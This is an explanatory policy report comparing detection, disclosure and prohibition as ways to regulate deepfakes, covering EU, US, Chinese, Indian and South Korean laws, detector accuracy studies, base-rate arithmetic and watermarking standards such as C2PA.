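# Detection, disclosure or prohibition: how deepfakes should be regulated

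## What a deepfake is in law, and the three ways to regulate it

A deepfake is an image, sound recording or video made or altered with artificial intelligence that would falsely appear to be authentic. Examples include a fake nude of a classmate, a telephone message in a candidate's cloned voice, and a video call in which a swindler appears with a finance director's face. Lawmakers have three main ways to limit the damage. They can rely on technology that detects fakes, require makers and platforms to disclose them, or prohibit some fakes and the tools that produce them. Which of these does the most good, and for which kind of deepfake, is disputed.

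Two sets of duties took effect in 2026. The disclosure rules of the EU AI Act have applied since 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) gave platforms one year to set up a procedure for removing intimate images published without the subject's consent. President Trump signed it on 19 May 2025, according to The National Law Review's *U.S. Enacts Take It Down Act*, so the deadline was 19 May 2026.

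US courts have struck down or restricted several state laws on election deepfakes. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down California's AB 2655, which required platforms to remove election deepfakes (Bloomberg Government, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*, 2025). Later that month the same judge held the state's ban on deceptive election content unconstitutional in *Kohls v. Bonta* (U.S. District Court, E.D. California, 2025). In January 2026 a court struck down Hawaii's disclaimer requirement for deceptive election deepfakes (The Volokh Conspiracy, *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down*, 2026). In September a court stopped Montana from enforcing its law against a former legislator and a political committee (Lutey, *Federal court blocks Montana’s AI campaign ad law*, 2026).

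Governments keep adding rules on online misinformation. *Beyond Falsehoods 2026* (Abbas, Chesterman and Putra, 2026) counted 11 new instruments worldwide in 2016, 46 in 2023, 67 in 2024 and 71 in 2025. The count includes drafts and non-binding codes, omits US state laws, and covers much besides deepfakes. The change in content matters more than the totals. Older measures tended to ban "false information" outright, while newer ones single out particular harms, including deepfakes.

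### Three legal definitions

The AI Act has the widest definition. Article 3(60) covers images, audio and video that AI has generated or manipulated, if the content "resembles existing persons, objects, places, entities or events" and a viewer or listener would wrongly take it for genuine or true. The content does not have to show a person, so a faked flood or a flattering AI picture of a product can qualify. The maker's intention does not matter. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a clip that would fool only children can count as a deepfake if the publisher could foresee that children would see it.

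California's AB 2839, a 2024 law reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2839 (Election Advertisements)* (2024), defines "materially deceptive content" as audio or visual media that someone has intentionally created or modified by digital means and that "would falsely appear to a reasonable person to be an authentic record". The definition covers media made with ordinary editing software as well as with AI. The ban is much narrower than the definition. It applies around elections, to people who distribute the material knowingly and with malice, and only to false portrayals of candidates, elected officials, election officials, or voting sites and equipment.

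The TAKE IT DOWN Act has the narrowest scope. It defines a "digital forgery" as an intimate picture of an identifiable individual, made or altered by AI or other technical means, that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". A picture is intimate if it shows nudity or sexual conduct, as defined in the US Code. Because the definition covers only pictures, a cloned voice alone is not a digital forgery under the Act.

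Three test cases bring out the differences.

| | EU AI Act | California AB 2839 | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retouched portrait | Usually outside, depending on context | Outside if the changes are minor | Outside: not an intimate image |
| Obvious cartoon | Outside | Outside | Not a digital forgery |
| Realistic scene of an invented person | Inside, on the Commission's reading | Fits the definition, but the ban applies only if the scene misrepresents a listed subject | Outside: no identifiable individual |

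Retouching is the hardest case, because no clear line separates minor edits from substantial ones. *What constitutes a Deep Fake?* (2024) examined how a digital photograph is processed, from the camera sensor to editing software, and found that the AI Act gave no clear answer for functions such as Google's "best take", which merges several shots of a group so that everyone looks good. The Commission's later guidelines help somewhat. Cosmetic adjustments, colour correction and the removal of a passer-by will often fall outside the definition, while heavier editing of a news photograph may fall within it. Sekwenz (2026), in *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?*, proposes asking whether AI "materially changes the communicative status of content". This is a better test than whether anyone used AI, but it is hardly more precise. In Montana, a political committee that later went to court had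 added pride flags and preferred pronouns to photographs of candidates on its flyers. Three candidates filed complaints under the state's deepfake law, according to AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen*.

Drawn cartoons clearly fall outside the definition of a deepfake, but parody is harder to classify. Common Cause, an advocacy group that defended AB 2839, argued that the law did not cover jokes and satire because they would deceive no reasonable person. The court disagreed. Ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satirical videos, which used AI to reproduce politicians' voices, for real ones. A work falls within the definition because it is realistic, even if its purpose is comic. EU law still requires a disclosure for evident satire, but allows it to be less obtrusive.

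The TAKE IT DOWN Act has no express exception for cartoons. However, an older federal definition of "indistinguishable", for sexual images of minors, excludes drawings and cartoons, according to the text on GovInfo, and the ordinary meaning of the word also suggests excluding them. The Act's removal duty is worded differently and applies to any "intimate visual depiction", so a crude fake nude that nobody would mistake for a real image might fall outside the criminal offence but still have to be removed.

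The Commission's guidelines count depictions of invented people as deepfakes if such people could plausibly exist, because realistic inventions can also mislead. However, the word "existing" in the AI Act would seem to exclude people made up by a model. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

### Four kinds of harm

Sexual deepfakes injure the person they depict. They are a form of nonconsensual intimate imagery, which covers real or synthetic sexual images of a person that others share, or under some laws merely make, without that person's consent. Much of the injury can occur even when viewers know the image is fake, because they can still use it to humiliate the person depicted.

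Election deepfakes depend on being believed. The evidence in *Kohls v. Bonta* included phone calls, purportedly from President Biden, urging people not to vote in the 2024 New Hampshire primary. Fraud also depends on being believed, but it may need to deceive only one person. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (Gazis, Karypidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a fraudster who imitates an executive on a call to authorise a transfer. Such a call never appears on a public platform, where a moderator or another viewer might challenge it.

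The remaining harm does not require a deepfake. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. Researchers call this gain the liar's dividend. Gazis and colleagues distinguish it from a slower process in which authentic recordings in general lose their value as evidence. Removing individual deepfakes does not help a person whose genuine recording nobody believes.

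These harms are difficult to count. In the EU's database of platforms' moderation decisions, Sekwenz found about 153 million entries under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million recorded a removal and only 1.4 million a label. However, platforms report these entries themselves, and the entries do not establish that a platform acted because the content was synthetic. They also do not measure how common deepfakes are or how many people they hurt.

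### Who must act, and when

Detection is left to whoever receives the content, such as a platform, a bank, a newsroom or a court. It begins after the fake exists and needs nothing from its maker. Disclosure is the responsibility of those who produce and publish the content. Under EU law, the company that supplies an AI system (the provider) must build a machine-readable signal into what the system generates. The person or body that uses the system (the deployer) must tell viewers that a deepfake is artificial, at the latest when they first encounter it. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal, non-professional purposes is not a deployer. Prohibition applies in advance to would-be makers, publishers or toolmakers, and the state enforces it afterwards.

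A detector is software that estimates from the content itself whether it is synthetic, while a marking is a signal that the generating system adds. A marking can be a watermark, carried in the pixels, sound or word choices and read with a matching tool, or provenance metadata, a signed record of how the file was made that is attached to it. The main standard for these records is C2PA, also called Content Credentials. People often confuse detectors with markings, and the difference matters most when the maker is hostile. If a fraudster uses a tool that adds no markings, a watermark reader will find nothing, but a detector may still work, with some errors. The AI Act blurs the distinction a little, because it requires providers to make their output "detectable" as well as marked.

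A label is a notice that people can see or hear, whereas a marking is a signal that somebody has to read and turn into words on a screen. The European Commission therefore holds that deployers cannot rely on the provider's marking to meet their own duty. Platforms that only host other people's content are not deployers, so the AI Act merely lets the Commission encourage them to help. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, lists prominent labels among the steps the largest platforms can take to reduce the risks they create.

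The TAKE IT DOWN Act contains a criminal offence aimed at individuals and a notice and removal system aimed at platforms. The offence covers knowingly publishing an intimate image, and a prosecutor must prove it in court. Under notice and removal, a platform has 48 hours from a valid request to take the image down, whether or not anyone finds the publisher. Making a forgery and keeping it private is not an offence under the Act.

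Bans on content are also distinct from bans on tools. A content ban applies to a particular picture or recording, while a tool ban applies to the supplier of software such as a nudification tool, which turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude. A tool ban can take effect before there is any victim, but it also risks covering software with innocent uses.

Governments also use other instruments. Abbas and colleagues sort the world's rules on false and harmful information into six models, which include remedies for victims and public education. Provenance rules and criminal law each have their own model, but detection does not, perhaps because it is more often a means of meeting another duty than a duty in itself.

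### What each argument has to prove

The case for relying on detection has three premises:

1. Software can tell deepfakes from authentic items with an error rate that its users can tolerate.
2. It will go on doing so as generators improve.
3. Somebody who can prevent the harm acts on the result in time.

How many errors are tolerable depends on the use, and especially on how rare fakes are. Suppose that one upload in a hundred is a deepfake, and that a detector catches 95% of deepfakes but wrongly flags 5% of authentic items. It will raise about five false alarms for every fake it finds. A bank that telephones a customer to check a suspicious request can tolerate that, but a platform that deletes whatever the software flags probably cannot. It is also uncertain whether detection will keep working. Gazis and colleagues describe the field as an arms race, in which better generators leave fewer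 traces and platforms' compression changes those that remain.

Disclosure needs the cooperation of more people:

1. Those who make deepfakes comply, by marking them, labelling them or both.
2. The label reaches the people who see or hear the content.
3. Those people notice it, understand it and discount the content accordingly.

The argument for disclosure is weak for fraud, because swindlers have every reason not to label their fakes. It is also weak for sexual images, because even if every maker complied and every viewer understood the label, a fake nude of the victim would still be in circulation. Disclosure is more promising for election material, because some of its makers are campaigns with names and addresses, and a voter who discounts a false video is not deceived by it.

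The argument for prohibition is:

1. Lawmakers can define the harmful class of deepfakes, or of tools, clearly enough for people to know what is forbidden.
2. Authorities can identify offenders and reach them.
3. The ban spares lawful speech.

Defining a fake may be easier than defining a harmful one. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California found AB 2839 too vague because of phrases such as "reasonably likely to harm the reputation or electoral prospects of a candidate", not because of the words "authentic record". The court observed that a fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please some voters and repel others. Under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a prosecutor in a case involving an adult must show that the publisher intended harm or that harm occurred, rather than that harm was likely.

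A single law may depend on more than one of these approaches. A platform that must remove "known identical copies" of an intimate image needs a way to find them, and an obvious one is hash matching, which compares digital fingerprints of files. AB 2839 combined a ban with disclosure by permitting satire only with a label. The label would have filled the entire screen in many videos, which the court also counted against the law.

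## How well detectors work, and what the law could rest on them

Developers train a detector on thousands of items already labelled authentic or synthetic, adjusting the software until it separates the two groups. The detector often relies on traces that people do not notice. Gazis and colleagues describe several: seams where a new face meets the original picture, irregularities in an image's fine texture, and video frames whose lighting or lip movements do not quite follow from the frames before.

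The finished detector gives each new item a score, usually between 0 and 1, and a higher score means the item is more likely to be synthetic. Somebody must choose the threshold above which an item counts as fake. A lower threshold catches more fakes but flags more authentic items, and a higher one does the reverse. A better detector can reduce both kinds of error at once.

Because of this trade-off, accuracy alone can mislead. *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) tested 36 detectors on 100 images chosen for difficulty, 79 fake and 21 real. A detector that called every image fake would have been 79% accurate. One free model, dima806, came close to doing that. It caught all the fakes but also flagged 19 of the 21 real images, and its accuracy was 81%. A commercial detector from Hive flagged no real images but caught only 30% of the fakes, so its accuracy was 45%.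 Yet Hive's scores separated fake from real images much better than dima806's did. Its accuracy was low because its default threshold was too high for these images.

Researchers measure how well a detector separates fakes from authentic items by the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen authentic item, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Hive's AUC was 0.90 and the free model's was 0.66. Tests on speech more often report an equal error rate. *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) defines this as the error rate at the threshold where the share of fakes the detector misses equals the share of genuine recordings it wrongly flags. An equal error rate of 0% is perfect and 50% is chance.

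Neither measure shows how many authentic uploads a platform would take down. For that, the platform needs to know what share of fakes the detector catches at a given false-positive rate (the share of authentic items it wrongly labels synthetic).

### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

New generators may not leave the traces that a detector has learned. In *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, Miyachi and Uys (2026) tested their company BitMind's detector on images from 21 generators. It separated fakes from real images almost perfectly for 18 of them, but its AUC fell to 0.856 for a model called Hourglass. Most current generators compose an image in a compressed form and then decode it into pixels, whereas Hourglass works on the pixels directly. Miyachi and Uys suspect that their detector relies partly on traces of the decoding step, though they acknowledge that it had no trouble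 with some other generators that skip this step.

Social platforms also shrink and recompress what people upload, which destroys much of the fine detail that detectors use. In a test on face swaps, shrinking the images reduced BitMind's AUC from 0.94 to 0.80. The AUC of SBI, an older detector, fell from 0.86 to 0.36, which means it usually rated a real image as more likely to be fake than a face swap.

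Ordinary edits such as text overlays and beauty filters also make detectors less accurate. In *Why Does Deepfake Detection Fail in the Real World?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors that were about 99% accurate on a laboratory collection. Accuracy fell to about 66% when they laid semi-transparent text or logos over the videos. In another test, heavy skin smoothing raised the share of real faces that one detector wrongly flagged from 27% to 39%, and heavy face brightening raised the share of fakes that it missed from 22% to 35%.

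Partial edits are hard to detect because most of the picture is authentic, which pulls the overall score towards "real". At its default threshold, BitMind's detector caught every fully synthetic image from DALL-E 3 and FLUX, but only 41% to 53% of the images from four tools that fill in part of a picture. It still scored those images higher than most real ones, so a lower threshold would have caught more of them but also raised more false alarms. Deshmukh and colleagues likewise call photographs retouched with a phone's AI tools the hardest group in their collection. Fake nudes made from a real photograph are also partial edits, so detectors may have the same weakness with them.

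### Tests on material from real circulation

Two tests that predate the current generation of tools are still common reference points. The dataset of the 2020 Deepfake Detection Challenge contains videos made under controlled conditions. Newer detectors do well on it, and BitMind reports an AUC of 0.95. Deepfake-Eval-2024 consists of items that people shared online during 2024. According to Miyachi and Uys, the AUC of leading free detectors was 45% to 50% lower on it than on academic tests, and no commercial product reached 90% accuracy.

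Detectors still struggle with video. Yang and colleagues collected more than 5,000 clips from TikTok, YouTube and three Chinese platforms. A detector called LAA-Net was 99% accurate on a standard laboratory set but only 69% accurate on these clips. *Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested detectors on political material, mostly from the United States, that fact-checkers or news media had verified as real or fake. On 173 videos, the best detector from a university or government had an AUC of 0.74. Paid tools generally did better than free ones, but every kind had trouble, particularly with video.

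Detectors for photographs are a poor substitute for video detectors. *FakeI2V-Bench* (2026) applied 12 of them to frames from generated videos and found that 10 did worse than on still images, with one falling from an AUC of 0.92 to 0.55.

A detector held to a strict limit on false alarms can miss most fakes. Miyachi and Uys tested BitMind's video detector on 814 clips from Deepfake-Eval-2024. Its AUC was 0.82, slightly above that of the best commercial product in the original study. With the threshold set so that it flagged 1% of authentic clips, it caught 24% of the fakes.

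Results for images are better but vary widely with the collection tested. The best university or government detector in Lin and colleagues' study again had an AUC of about 0.75 on 232 political images. At a 1% false-positive rate, BitMind's image detector caught 58% of the fakes in Deepfake-Eval-2024 but between 96% and 99% of those in WildRF, a collection from Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, so a vendor could truthfully advertise either result.

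In *VendorBench-100*, the best product, from Neural Defend, caught 99% of the fakes it judged and wrongly flagged 3 of the 21 real images. The runner-up, from Reality Defender, caught 84% and wrongly flagged 2. Twenty-one real images are too few to establish a false-positive rate, because a detector that wrongly flags 10% of real images would still flag none of the 21 about one time in nine.

Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) report the most demanding test of audio detectors in *ML-ITW*. They collected 24,529 speech segments, about 28 hours in all, featuring 180 public figures in 14 languages on seven platforms. They tested eleven academic detectors, which had equal error rates between 40% and 50%, close to guessing. One of them had an error rate of 0.15% on a standard laboratory set and 49% on this one. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) suggests that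 this happens because detectors learn the peculiarities of the laboratory recordings so thoroughly that they do not recognise fakes made elsewhere.

Commercial detectors may do better, although the evidence comes from older and different recordings. The best of eight commercial products was right 89% of the time on the audio in Deepfake-Eval-2024, according to *Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* (2026). One error in nine would be a lot for a bank that screens thousands of genuine callers. Speech that has been played through a loudspeaker and recorded again is harder to classify. The paper gives equal error rates of 38% to 56% for detectors not trained for this.

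### How well people do without help

People cannot be relied on to catch the deepfakes that detectors miss. The newest meta-analysis, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026), combined 36 studies in which 13,197 participants judged still images of faces. They were right 56.1% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and did better on real faces than on fake ones. In experiments that tried to improve performance, accuracy was 62.2%.

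An earlier meta-analysis, *As good as chance*, covered more media. It pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants and found an overall accuracy of 55.5%, with 62% for audio, 57% for video and 53% for images. The confidence interval for each medium includes 50%.

Some viewers do better on some material. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants judged 76% of videos correctly, including 72% of the deepfakes. They were as confident about the deepfakes as about the real videos, even though they made more mistakes on the deepfakes, so their confidence was a poor guide to when they needed help.

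Listeners may be growing too suspicious of genuine recordings. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 listening game with 1,768 players and 138 speech generators. Players recognised 71% of the fakes, almost the same as five years earlier, but their accuracy on genuine speech fell from 73% to 64%. The players were volunteers, and part of the fall may reflect the choice of clips, because at least some of the genuine recordings came from newer collections. If the change is real, it increases the liar's dividend, because people are more likely to believe a politician who disowns a genuine recording.

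A detector that Müller and Choong ran alongside the game was right 94.5% of the time. Detectors can therefore be far more accurate than people on material that resembles their training data. Most of the fakes in the game came from research collections, so the result is consistent with the poor scores on recordings from social media.

### What a flag is worth

On the platform imagined earlier, 1% of uploads are deepfakes, and the detector catches 95% of them but wrongly flags 5% of authentic uploads. Out of 1,000,000 uploads, it would flag 9,500 of the 10,000 deepfakes and 49,500 authentic uploads. Only 16% of its 59,000 flags would be correct.

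Reducing the false-positive rate to 0.1% cuts the false alarms to 990 and makes about 91% of the flags correct. The table compares these two hypothetical detectors with BitMind's results on Deepfake-Eval-2024, assuming the same error rates would hold on the platform.

| Detector | Deepfakes caught, of 10,000 | Authentic items flagged, of 990,000 | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
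| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 5% | 9,500 | 49,500 | 16% |
| Catches 95%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 9,500 | 990 | 91% |
| BitMind, images (58%, 1%) | 5,800 | 9,900 | 37% |
| BitMind, video (24%, 1%) | 2,360 | 9,900 | 19% |

None of the tests on circulating material described above established the combination in the second row, and most could not have. The video part of Deepfake-Eval-2024 has 429 authentic clips, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would, on average, flag fewer than one of them.

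A detector's flags are more likely to be correct when there is already a reason for suspicion. If it checks only suspicious items, such as those reported by users or odd-looking payment requests, and half of them are fake, 95% of the flags from the first detector in the table are correct. Screening everything is therefore much harder than checking a few doubtful items, even with the same software.

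### Will detection last?

Pessimists argue that a detector is always trained on past fakes, so its accuracy declines as new generators appear unless its developers keep updating it. An attacker also needs only one kind of fake that the detector misses, and can deliberately alter a fake to get it through. In one test of such alterations, the AUC of BitMind's image detector fell from 0.97 to 0.70 under the strongest one.

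Developers can also retrain detectors. BitMind pays outside participants to produce new fakes and submit improved detectors, and periodically releases a new version of its detector. Miyachi and Uys tested successive versions on the same recent material. Between November 2025 and April 2026, the AUC rose from 0.84 to 0.90 for images and from 0.86 to 0.94 for video. Because the later versions had trained on output from the generators in the test, the experiment measured how quickly a detector can catch up with known generators and didn't test how well it handles entirely new ones.

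A second experiment comes closer to that. It tested the April versions of the detectors on fakes that participants made in late June and early July, and they detected 92% of the images and 80% of the videos. The test included no authentic items, so it gives no false-positive rate.

Broader training data also helps detect fake speech. *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) raised the detection rate for one commercial voice generator, MiniMax, from 76% to 92%. Li and colleagues kept a detector's design fixed and changed only its training recordings. On their social-media collection, the equal error rate ranged from 49% with the least useful training set to 28% with the best.

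Combining detectors protects against the worst failures. BitMind's image detector averages four models, each of which did badly on some type of fake. One had an AUC of only 0.21 on a well-known set of face swaps, while the combination scored at least 0.85 on each of 31 types. But on shrunken or recompressed images, the combination did worse than the best single model.

The evidence so far suggests that detection can keep working only if somebody keeps paying to update the detectors. Even then, new generators will be harder to detect for weeks or months, and a fraud or an election may be over by the time detectors are updated. A law that approved a named product, or accepted an accuracy figure from a single year, would soon be out of date.

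### Removal, review and evidence

Automatic removal requires the lowest error rate, because a false alarm silences someone before anyone has reviewed the upload. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a platform where 99% of uploads are authentic would delete 9,900 authentic uploads in every million. Current results do not support a general duty to remove whatever a detector flags, least of all for video.

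Detecting that a sexual image is synthetic also does not establish that it must be removed under the TAKE IT DOWN Act. Removal depends on consent, which a detector cannot determine, and victims need the same protection when the image is real.

Human review can tolerate more false alarms because a flag only starts an inquiry. But a reviewer who only looks at the item again will add little, because people are poor at spotting deepfakes unaided. *Beyond Seeing Is Believing* (2026) notes that people and detectors make different mistakes, so combining their judgements can help, but that a detector's wrong verdict can also mislead the person. Review works better when the reviewer has other evidence, such as the original file, the account's history or a witness.

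A bank can get such evidence by calling the customer back on a known number. The difficulty is speed, because most audio detectors expect a complete recording, while a telephone call arrives bit by bit, as *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* points out.

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party who offers a recording must first show enough to support a finding that it is what the party claims. If the judge admits it, the judge or jury then decides how much weight it deserves. Courts therefore need to know how strongly a technical check supports a claim about the recording. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva, 2026) proposes expressing this as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the check gives a certain result when the claim is true than when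 it is false.

The same arithmetic applies to detectors. If one flags 95% of fakes and 5% of authentic items, a flag has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5 = 19. Multiplying the earlier odds by this ratio gives the new odds:

odds after the flag = likelihood ratio × odds before the flag

If a recording had a 1% chance of being fake before the detector flagged it, the odds were 1 to 99. The flag raises them to 19 to 99, a probability of 16%, as on the imaginary platform. If other evidence had already put the chance at 50%, the flag raises it to 95%. An expert who reports only the detector's error rates has therefore not told the court how likely the recording is to be fake.

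Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva suggest a minimum likelihood ratio of 10 for admission as evidence. A flag from BitMind's video detector, when it is set to wrongly flag 1% of authentic clips, has a ratio of about 24 and would qualify. A clean result is almost no evidence that a video is genuine, because about 99% of authentic clips would get one but so would 76% of fakes, a ratio of only 1.3.

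These ratios also hold only if the recording in dispute resembles the test material. A court cannot read a detector's raw score as a probability either. Miyachi and Uys found that their image detector was badly overconfident on one large set of degraded face swaps.

None of the three laws compared in the previous section orders platforms to run a detector. The AI Act comes closest, but it requires the companies that supply generators to make the output detectable. According to *Deepfake detection in generative AI* (Romero-Moreno, 2025), the UK's Online Safety Act makes platforms responsible for harmful content, and China requires labels and a review of algorithms. Lin and colleagues report that the U.S. government has encouraged detection through executive orders and its AI Action Plan.

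A law that requires detectors to be tested may be better than one that requires them to be used. Yang and colleagues call for rules requiring developers to test detectors on changing, real-world material before deployment. Such rules would be most useful if developers also had to repeat the tests regularly and publish, for each medium, the share of fakes caught at a low false-positive rate.

### Authentic recordings wrongly flagged

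False alarms are a particular danger for news and political speech. Footage from a protest or a disaster is often shaky, compressed and covered with captions, and detectors do worst on such material. *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026) tested seven detectors on real crisis footage and on AI-generated crisis videos from nine sources. In 26 of the 63 pairings of detector and source, the real footage tended to get the higher fake score. In those cases, a platform that relied on the detector would suppress eyewitness footage and let fabricated videos through.

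A wrong flag also does harm even if nothing is removed. If a detector calls a genuine recording of a candidate synthetic, the candidate can cite the result as independent support for denying that it is real. This is a practical risk because people are most likely to check disputed items. Lin and colleagues' collection of political material includes authentic images that someone had alleged were deepfakes.

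Detection errors may burden speakers of some languages more than others. Li and colleagues broke down the results of three speech detectors by language. One had an equal error rate of 5% for Hungarian and 54% for Ukrainian, while another had 1% for Hebrew and 80% for French. An average, or a result for English, is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform in other languages. The samples for some languages were small, and the difficult languages differed between detectors, so these figures do not show that speakers of any one language are always worse off.

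Differences within a language are harder to see, because test collections contain too few kinds of genuine speech. In *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems*, Kwok, Yip and colleagues (2025) found that many collections use a single recording environment and style, such as clean speech read aloud. A detector can score well on such a collection and still flag people as fake when they speak spontaneously, emotionally or in a noisy room.

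Romero-Moreno is also concerned that racial bias in deepfake technology may lead to people of colour being misidentified. The main results of the tests on circulating images and video described above do not compare false-positive rates by race, so they do not establish how large that effect is. A platform using one of these detectors would not know from those results whose authentic pictures it was most likely to remove.

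## Disclosure duties and whether they are obeyed

The company whose software generated an image knows that it is synthetic, whereas a detector has to infer it. Disclosure rules are meant to pass that knowledge on to the viewer. The provider marks the file, the deployer adds a visible label, and the platform reads the marking and shows its own label.

In September 2026, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues followed a set of files from generation to posting (*Drowning in AI Slop*, 2026). One was a photorealistic picture of a person walking down a street, which they had generated with ChatGPT. OpenAI's system had attached both provenance metadata and a watermark. The researchers posted the picture on three platforms to see whether each would label it automatically. Within a day, Instagram and X had labelled it, but TikTok had not.

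### How markings work and how they get lost

Under the C2PA standard, the generating software creates provenance metadata by computing a hash (a short code that changes if anyone alters the picture), storing it with details of where the picture came from, and signing the record with a secret key. A reader's software checks the record by recomputing the hash, comparing it with the stored one, and confirming that the signature traces back to a trusted authority. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva explain that nobody can feasibly forge such a record without the key, although someone who stole the key could.

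Removing the record is far easier than forging it. A screenshot creates a new file without the record, and platforms often remove it when they recompress an upload.

A watermark survives more of this treatment because it is part of the picture. Many image generators start from random noise and refine it step by step. The Tree-Ring method hides a circular pattern in that noise, and its reading tool runs the process backwards to look for the pattern. Stable Signature adjusts the last stage of the generator so that every picture it produces carries the same hidden code. An attacker can still damage these signals, for example by adding noise to the picture and having another model redraw it. Laitinen-Fredriksson Lundström-Imanov and Abdullayeva cite attacks that pushed detection below 50% for all three leading types of image watermark.

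Text has no pixels, so its watermark lies in the choice of words. A language model picks each word from several plausible candidates. In the best-known scheme, a secret key and the preceding word divide the vocabulary into a "green" and a "red" list, and the model slightly favours green words. Someone with the key can then count them. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of *T* words should contain about *T*/2 green words. The test measures how far the actual number, *G*, exceeds that:

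z = (G − T/2) ÷ √(T/4)

If the watermark raises the share of green words to 65%, a text of 200 words has 130 of them, and z is 4.2. Chance would produce such a result in fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts. A text of 20 words has 13 green words, and z is only 1.3. Chance would produce at least that many in about one in eight unmarked texts. Short passages are therefore hard to identify, and so are rewritten ones, because rewriting replaces green words with others.

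### What EU law requires of providers

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2026 interpret Article 50(2) of the AI Act as a single duty to mark output and make the marking detectable, so a provider that embeds a watermark but offers no way to read it has not complied. The duty covers text, images, audio and video, and applies to providers outside the EU if people use their output in the EU.

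Minor edits such as cropping a picture, removing red-eye or reducing noise are exempt from marking, but a tool that replaces a face or inserts a person must mark the result.

The marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as is technically feasible. The last phrase matters, because according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, no current technique meets all four requirements. A voluntary code of practice, published in June 2026, therefore asks for two techniques at once. Signatories add signed metadata, for which IPTC thinks only C2PA fits the description, and an imperceptible watermark. They also undertake to:

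- keep existing metadata markings when their system transforms a file, where this is feasible;
- forbid users to strip the metadata;
- give the public a free means of checking content from their systems.

Fact-checkers currently have to try each company's tool in turn. The code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to adopt a common way of sending a query to the right tool.

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, judged the code adequate in July, according to the law firm Reed Smith. Signing it makes compliance easier to demonstrate. A company that does not sign must explain how its own measures meet the law and can expect more questions from regulators.

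The European Commission (2026) lists 95 signatories to the providers' section, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Of the ten companies whose generators Rijsbosch and colleagues tested, only Google, Meta and OpenAI are on the list. The deployers' section has 192 signatories. They include newspapers, advertising agencies, consultancies and the National Bank of Romania, which are unlikely sources of malicious deepfakes.

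### What EU law requires of deployers

Under Article 50(4), viewers must be able to notice the deployer's label without using a special tool or searching through menus. A notice at the start of a video may not be enough if people are likely to join halfway through. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers a common icon in three variants, but deployers may use other labels.

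Art and fiction may also use the less obtrusive disclosure allowed for satire, but only if it is evident to the audience that the work is art or fiction. Under the guidelines, a manipulated picture of a politician that clearly mocks a policy qualifies, while pictures of celebrities doing things they never did are excluded if they have no satirical or fictional purpose. A work that both informs and entertains must follow the ordinary disclosure rule.

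The exemption for personal use is much wider. The Commission's examples include people who make deepfakes and spread them on social media in a personal capacity. Its consultation draft in May was stricter about deepfakes made public. Under the final version, an influencer who earns money from posts must label a deepfake, as must a volunteer acting under a political party's authority, but a private supporter who posts the same clip on their own account need not. The company that supplied the generator must still mark the clip, but whether viewers of an unlabelled clip learn that it is a deepfake depends on the platform, and the AI Act does not oblige platforms to read the marking.

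Generators already on the market when the duties took effect in August 2026 had until 2 December to comply with the marking rule, as the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) confirms. The labelling rule applied from August, but deepfakes made before then do not need a label. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small companies, whichever is lower). The grace period has only just ended, so there cannot yet be much of a record of these fines.

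### China, India, South Korea and California

China acted earlier and gives platforms a larger role. Its labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require a label that people can see or hear and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when they find it. If it is missing, the platform labels the content as possibly synthetic when the uploader declares it to be AI-generated, and as suspected synthetic when the platform finds only other traces of AI. Users can ask the provider for a copy without the visible label, but they must then label it themselves, and the provider must keep a record for at least six months.

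India amended its rules for online intermediaries in February 2026. Services that let people create realistic synthetic images, sound or video must label the results prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Large social media platforms must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic, take technical steps to check the answer, and display a label. A platform that knowingly ignores these duties risks losing its protection from liability for what users post.

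South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It requires businesses that supply AI products or services to label generated content and to give clear notice when the content is realistic enough to be mistaken for real. As in the EU, artistic works may carry a less intrusive notice, and ordinary users have no duty. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would impose no fines for at least the first year.

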